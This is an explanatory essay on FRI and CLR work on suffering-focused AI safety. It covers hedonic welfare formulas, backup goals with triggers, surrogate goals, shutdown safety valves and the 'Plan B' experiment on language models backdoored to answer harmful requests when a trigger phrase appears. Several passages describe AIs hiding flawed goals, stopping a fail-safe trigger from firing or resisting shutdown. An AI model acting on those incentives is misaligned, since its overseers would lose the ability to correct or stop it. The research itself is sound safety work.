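In May 2018, Oesterheld, in *Towards a Formalization of Hedonic Well-being in Physicalist World Models*, adapted the formula for hedonistic utilitarians. He posted it as a preprint and gave FRI as his affiliation. He uses a theory called attitudinal hedonism, on which people are happy to the extent that they believe their preferences to be fulfilled. Only one part of the formula changes:

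H(a@i) = Σᵤ P(u | a@i) × E[u(h) | a]

The letter a stands for the agent, which is still a physical structure. The formula replaces u(h), the score the history actually gets, with E[u(h) | a], the score one would expect given only the agent's physical state. The idea is that a brain usually gets into a certain state by learning that something is true, so the state carries information about the world. Oesterheld's example is Anna, whose main goal is to preserve the environment. Her memories of reading books, looking at statistics and visiting the Arctic suggest that the environment is in bad shape, so the formula counts her as unhappy even if the environment is doing better than she thinks.

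The two measures can differ widely. The eight-cell structure had a welfare of 0.55 in a history that scored 0.8 on the simple goal and 0.2 on the complex one. If its cells indicated scores of only 0.3 and 0.2, its hedonic welfare would be about 0.26.

Oesterheld acknowledges that the formula assumes agents know everything someone could infer from their bodies, though nobody can consult their own body in that way. He thinks that assuming rationality works well enough for inferring preferences but seems to fail for beliefs. He suggests looking only at the algorithm a brain carries out, but concedes that it is hard to say which algorithm a physical object is carrying out. Overlap between structures makes this worse. For example, Anna and an unopened letter on her desk together form a structure that contains the letter's news, so the formula would treat that structure as if it had read the letter.

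People also draw the wrong conclusions from what they do know. In Oesterheld's example, Bob's information implies a 0.01% risk of dying in a car crash next year. Bob thinks he is a better driver than most and puts the risk at 0.0001%, so he is happier than the formula implies.

Another problem is that old beliefs count as much as new ones. Winning the lottery makes people very happy for a while, but years later the knowledge that they are rich adds little to their happiness. One could count only recent changes in belief, but that requires deciding when two structures are the same person at different times. One could also give more weight to beliefs the agent is currently thinking about.

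Many hedonists would reject Oesterheld's starting assumption. They usually take well-being to mean raw pleasure and pain, and someone can have a toothache while believing that everything they care about is going well. Oesterheld accepts that his assumption probably doesn't fully capture well-being. He also intends the new measure to be added up in the same global sum, so infinite totals and overlapping agents are still a problem.

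### How readers responded

When the *Synthese* paper came out, Oesterheld announced it on LessWrong and invited readers to discuss it. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, kept a copy of the paper among its files on moral patienthood, the question of which beings matter morally. Someone there evidently thought it was relevant, but the copy isn't evidence that it affected any grants.

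In Open Philanthropy's main study of the question, *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, Muehlhauser (2017) noted that moral patienthood could be a matter of degree, but he investigated only consciousness as a basis for it. He wrote that if a fish isn't conscious, he isn't sure he cares whether its preferences are satisfied, any more than he cares whether a chess computer wins. Someone who shares that intuition will think Oesterheld's formula counts the wrong things, even if it counts them well. The intuition is common but not universal. In *Sentientism and the Welfare Level View*, van der Deijl (2025) challenges two versions of the claim that all and only sentient beings have moral status.

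In a later critical essay on preference utilitarianism, niplav (2023) asks which physical structures have preferences and where in the world those preferences are. Oesterheld began with similar questions, though the essay does not mention Oesterheld. niplav argues that if only behaviour matters, every physical system has preferences and any system in equilibrium has already satisfied them, which is absurd. Oesterheld's point about entropy partly answers this, because almost any lump of matter can lie at rest, so the goal of lying at rest explains a particular boulder poorly.

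Oesterheld has a weaker answer to another of niplav's objections, about maximising the satisfaction of all possible preferences. The ideal being might then look nothing like a person. It could be an intricate, bacterium-sized web of diamond that wants very strongly to exist. Oesterheld's sum includes every agent that ever exists, so if satisfied preferences score above zero, a machine maximising that sum would have a reason to fill the world with whichever satisfied agents took the fewest resources to make.

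## Backup utility functions and the aim of failing less badly

Nobody can calculate which actions would maximize Oesterheld's welfare sum, so a machine that pursued it might do something terrible that its makers never foresaw. Many other ambitious goals carry the same risk, and a backup utility function is meant to limit the damage.

Oesterheld's 2016 report on the idea is hard to find today. The details below come from two papers by colleagues at FRI, and Oesterheld's own design may have differed. Gloor published the earlier paper in June 2016. He credited Tomasik with its central idea and thanked Oesterheld and Max Daniel for contributing to the ideas and scenarios. In the original subtitle, Gloor suggested that fail-safe measures might be FRI's "top intervention", but the subtitle of a later copy only argues in favour of them. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical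 Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) repeated the proposal and added a warning about it.

### How an AI could cause suffering

Gloor begins by listing what has to go right for a superintelligent AI to bring about a very good future. The right people have to build it first, and they have to know which values they want and how to put those values into a machine. They may also need the correct theory of rational choice and protection against many faults that are hard to foresee. Gloor gives no probabilities, but if four such conditions each had an independent 70% chance of being met, all four would be met only about 24% of the time.

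Avoiding the very worst outcomes may be easier than achieving good ones, because it may require getting fewer things right. A cook who ruins a soufflé can still use a fire blanket to keep the kitchen from burning down.

Gloor sorts the bad outcomes by how much control the builders had. In some, the builders get the AI they wanted, but their goals are bad. They might want to punish people they hate, or care only about humans. Even an AI that valued happiness might use suffering robot workers to settle space if designing happier ones would delay it.

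In a near miss, the builders know the risks and try to get the goals right, but make a mistake. For example, they might try to describe human-like beings and the conditions in which they flourish. If a programming error made the conditions miserable, the AI would fill as much of the universe as it could with miserable beings. Sotala and Gloor add that an AI could learn the wrong lesson from human history. Some people in Victorian London opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause improper dreams, and an AI that gave too much weight to such values might rank them above the relief of pain.

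An uncontrolled AI has goals that nobody intended. These probably have nothing to do with sentient beings, so any suffering would be a side effect. The AI might run worker programs that can suffer, simulate evolution in enough detail to create sentient animals, or go to war with another AI.

A near miss could therefore cause more suffering than a complete loss of control, because an AI that cares about minds has a reason to create many of them. Safety researchers might bring an AI most of the way to human values and make the worst outcomes more likely. Gloor argues that researchers should work first on the problems that lead to the worst near misses.

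### A second goal behind the first

Some of Gloor's fail-safe measures would make the worst failures less likely. Others, such as a backup goal, would make a failure less harmful once it happens. Gloor calls these "graceful fails".

In this design, programmers give the AI a main goal, a set of safety criteria, a trigger and a backup goal. If the main goal as implemented does not meet the criteria, the trigger fires and the AI pursues the backup goal instead. In the near miss with the miserable beings, one criterion might be that the first few beings are glad to be alive. If they are not, the AI could stop making them and only answer questions. Sotala and Gloor mention another modest goal for an AI, to buy people more time to work out what its goals should be. Gloor also speaks of "multi-layered" goals, so the backup goal could have its own criteria and an even simpler backup.

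Gloor thinks backup goals would be easiest to introduce in projects where the likely failure is a near miss, because the builders already worry about safety and would be open to adding them. A careless team would have no reason to do so. Gloor suggests that such teams use "dummy goals" in early tests. A dummy goal should be easy to program, interesting enough for researchers to measure their progress with it, and tolerable if the AI unexpectedly becomes far more intelligent during a test. It needs no trigger because it is the AI's only goal.

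### When a backup is worth having

Suppose a main goal has a 70% chance of being right, with an outcome worth +100, and a 30% chance of being wrong, with an outcome worth −100. The expected value is 70 − 30 = 40. The programmers then add a backup goal worth +5. Its trigger fires in 80% of the cases where the main goal is wrong, but also misfires in 5% of the cases where it is right. (All these numbers are invented.)

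| Main goal | Trigger | Probability | Value | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Does not fire | 0.665 | +100 | 66.5 |
| Right | Misfires | 0.035 | +5 | 0.2 |
| Wrong | Fires | 0.240 | +5 | 1.2 |
| Wrong | Does not fire | 0.060 | −100 | −6.0 |

The expected value rises from 40 to about 62. The misfires lower it by about 3 points, because they replace an outcome worth 100 with one worth 5.

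If a wrong main goal leads to an outcome worth −1,000 instead, the backup raises the expected value from −230 to about +8. False alarms still lower the expected value by only about 3 points, so builders who fear terrible failures should accept more of them.

### Agreeing on the criteria

Gloor names two difficulties with backup goals. One is finding safety criteria that people with different values can all accept, and the other is making sure the backup takes over in the right circumstances.

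The same arithmetic shows why people might disagree about the backup. Someone who expects a successful AI to create vast numbers of happy lives might value success at +10,000 and failure at −100. With the same trigger, the backup would lower the expected value from 6,970 to about 6,645. This person would want a trigger that almost never misfires, even if it missed many failures, while someone who cares most about preventing suffering would want the opposite. Gloor says that fail-safe measures are positive, or at worst unobjectionable, for nearly all value systems. That is plausible for a backup that never misfires, but with a real trigger, most of the loss from false alarms would fall on people who value success highly.

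Builders might also change the safety criteria later. Owners who had paid for an ambitious AI and got a modest one, for example, could loosen them. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, raises a similar worry about an AI designed to switch itself off once it becomes too capable. Its owners would be tempted to turn it back on and make switching off a little harder each time.

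### Would the AI let the trigger fire?

An AI that pursues its main goal has a reason to prevent the trigger from firing, because it would stop pursuing that goal afterwards. Conitzer quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the similar problem of off switches: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". An AI with a badly flawed goal has more to hide than one with a good goal, but both have this incentive.

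If this reduced the share of failures that the trigger catches from 80% to 8%, the expected value in the first example would be about 39, slightly lower than with no backup. With failures valued at −1,000, the backup would still raise the expected value, but only from −230 to about −209.

Builders could check the main goal before the AI can interfere, but they would miss any fault that appears only later, when the AI has more power or meets a new situation.

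Conitzer's design removes the incentive to hide by reversing the order of the goals, so that the AI's primary goal is to be shut down and its secondary goal is to do useful work. The builders make the off switch hard to reach, but ensure that any dangerous ability would also let the AI reach it. A weak AI therefore does its work, while a dangerously strong one shuts itself down. Conitzer compares this to a tripwire that the AI wants to function. Because the design responds to ability rather than goals, it would stop a very capable AI with excellent goals and leave a less capable one with cruel goals running. It could supplement Gloor's safety criteria but not replace them.

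### What counts as a safe backup

The simplest backup would be for the AI to switch itself off. In engineering, whether this is safe depends on the machine. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, which can turn off if its sensors fail. A driverless car on the road may first need to slow down gradually and warn other drivers.

Conitzer shows how a very capable AI's attempt to switch itself off could go wrong. It might blow up the world to make sure it is off, or build other AIs to check that it stays off. It might also delay shutting down while it rearranges the world so that its plan can't fail. An AI that reasons like an evidential decision theorist might even help similar AIs shut down, since doing so would be evidence that they would do the same for it.

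Even a clean shutdown would be harmful if people had come to depend on the AI. The blog post *Idea safe fallback regulations for widely deployed AI* proposes that companies keep weaker, safer models ready to take over, much as hospitals have to keep backup power.

Gloor wants the backup goal to be simpler and less ambitious than the main one, but another argument in the same paper implies that an AI with a modest goal could still use vast resources and cause suffering. A "paperclip maximizer", an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, would put nearly all its resources into paperclips. A "paperclip protector", whose only goal is to keep one paperclip safe, could use a whole galaxy's resources on guards, research and simulations, which is where Gloor expects the suffering to occur. An unambitious backup therefore has to limit the AI's actions and resource use as well as its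 goal.

A group that cares most about suffering might make reducing suffering its AI's backup goal. Sotala and Gloor warn against this if there are several superintelligent AIs, because it could give another AI a reason to cause suffering. If one AI has fallen back on reducing suffering and another wants its resources, the second could create huge numbers of suffering minds, or threaten to, until the first gives in.

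Leaving suffering out of the backup goal is also risky. Gloor argues that an AI with no preference against suffering would create suffering minds if doing so helped its goal even slightly. The best compromise may be a backup goal that makes the AI do very little, since it would then have few uses for such minds and others would have little to threaten it with. But a passive AI would not stop anyone else from causing suffering.

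### Surrogate goals and keeping a distance from the worst

Surrogate goals are another idea of Oesterheld's that bears on extortion. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, he proposed them in unpublished work there in 2016, and Tobias Baumann first published a post about them in 2017. Oesterheld later developed a more formal and general version called "safe Pareto improvements".

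In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive, so Bob can threaten to kill her unless she pays. Alice therefore makes herself care intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. If Bob knows this, he will threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay, but if she doesn't and Bob carries out his threat, he makes a platinum sphere rather than killing her.

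The surrogate has to be something that hardly ever occurs by itself, or Alice would waste her life preventing it. It must also be separate from her real goal. If she chose "prevent murder", Bob could threaten both goals at once by threatening to kill her. Bob has to believe that she cares about the sphere, and the change should make threatening her neither more nor less attractive. If it became less attractive, people who make a living from threats might punish her for the change by targeting her life.

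A surrogate goal is added to the main goal, while a backup goal replaces it. Baumann also describes a dormant surrogate goal that becomes active only when someone makes a threat. This looks more like a backup because it needs a trigger, but its trigger would have to distinguish threats from ordinary bargaining, whereas a backup's trigger has to distinguish a bad main goal from a good one. An AI whose backup goal was to reduce suffering could also have a surrogate goal for others to threaten, if Baumann's conditions could be met.

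Yudkowsky had a similar idea independently but rejected it. In Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, he defines a hyperexistential risk as an AI outcome worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. Suppose an AI has a complete and correct description of human values, V. A single error that reversed the sign of V would make the AI maximise −V and so aim for the worst possible world by human standards. Yudkowsky considers adding a harmless event to V and ranking it as the worst outcome, so that an AI with its sign reversed would produce only that event. He thinks the AI would delete the addition from its successor's goals, because no one would have a reason to cause the event unless the AI cared about it. Baumann replies that the AI could also value keeping its new goals, and that some theories of rational choice avoid the problem.

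Yudkowsky prefers to keep early AIs from containing a full description of human values. People who label examples for such an AI could give death and fates worse than death the same "bad" label, so that reversing its goal would not single out the worst fates. A commenter on the page points out that this AI would be indifferent between causing a quick death for everyone and causing something far worse, even if those were the only options.

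This separation is built into the AI's design from the start and does not depend on detecting a failure. It also counts against a backup goal of reducing suffering, even if there is only one AI and nobody to extort it. Such a goal would need a description of suffering, and a single sign error would turn it into a goal of causing as much suffering as possible.

### Failing less badly in trained models

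The FRI papers assume that programmers can write a second goal as a backup to the first. Developers of language models mostly shape behaviour by training on examples, so they have no obvious place to put a second goal. But they can try to influence what a model does if their main training fails. Stastny (2025), then working for the Center on Long-Term Risk, presented an experiment of this kind in *Plan B*, a talk on 4 February 2025.

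Stastny argues that training might improve a misaligned model a little even if it can't fix the model completely. A model that only pretends to share its developers' goals may care a lot about some of its own aims and hardly at all about others, and training might still change the ones it cares little about.

In an early, deliberately silly test, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 to write "MEOW MEOW MEOW" whenever a trigger phrase appeared. They then trained it to answer ordinary requests in lowercase, without showing it the trigger. When they used the trigger again, the model often wrote the meows in lowercase, but in other runs the second round of training had removed the hidden behaviour. Since nobody cares whether AIs "kill us in lowercase or uppercase", Stastny needed a more useful result.

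In the main experiment, the researchers used three open models with roughly 8, 22 and 32 billion parameters. They first trained each model to refuse harmful requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions, unless a trigger phrase appeared. With the trigger, the models gave answers that another language model rated at about 7.5 out of 10 for usefulness. The researchers then used prompts without the trigger to train the models to prefer a refusal to a useless answer, and a useless answer to a useful one. They also trained them to keep helping with harmless requests.

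Ordinary training to refuse changed almost nothing when the trigger came back. The "Plan B" training removed most of the highly harmful answers. The models usually still complied, but with useless advice. They did about as well as before on two standard tests of ability, and the training also made some jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) less effective. But the models refused harmful requests less often in general, although the extra answers were almost never useful. Stastny said he would not recommend that a company adopt the method without thorough testing.

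Another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, suggested checking whether the middle option mattered or whether any unusual training would disturb the hidden behaviour. The team trained models to prefer an English refusal to a German one, and to prefer either refusal to a harmful answer. With a stock refusal sentence, the surprising German answers damaged the hidden behaviour. With more natural refusals, the German answers had less effect, and Plan B did better.

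This resembles a backup goal in that the developers rank a harmless failure above a harmful one. It doesn't need a separate trigger to detect the failure, which avoids one of Gloor's difficulties. But the researchers had themselves put the bad behaviour into the models, and they did not compare their method with standard ways of removing it. A model's own dangerous goals might be harder to change. Stastny also accepted that one could read the result as evidence that ordinary alignment can go further, in which case Plan B would be part of Plan A.

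According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research*, by November 2026 most of the institute's work fell under two agendas, one on safe Pareto improvements and one on the "personas" that language models take on. The second covers how malicious characters arise in training and how to keep them from spreading to new situations. In 2025, Daniel Tan, Anders Cairns Woodruff and colleagues tested "inoculation prompting", which means telling a model to show an unwanted trait during training and leaving out the instruction afterwards. They trained a model on answers in Spanish and all capitals while instructing it to speak Spanish. Without the instruction, it kept the capitals but answered in English. A 2026 follow-up by Kajetan Dymkiewicz and colleagues found that when every example uses the same prompt, similar prompts can still bring out the unwanted trait. Mixing in examples known to be safe,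 with varied prompts, largely prevented this.

A 2023 post on the institute's list, *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, is closer to Gloor's question. Nicolas Macé, Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton ask which kinds of misalignment would be especially bad, and how far developers could prevent those kinds even if they fail to make an AI do what they intend. An AI that wants to harm others is an obvious candidate for such misalignment.

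It is less clear what else to aim for. On Forethought's *Our research* page, Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill argue for training AIs to value each extra unit of resources less than the one before. Such an AI might be easier to bargain with, but Gloor's paperclip protector is an extreme case of this preference, and Gloor wanted to avoid it. Stastny listed this kind of preference among the properties that might matter in a misaligned AI, but said he was very uncertain about which of those properties developers should want.
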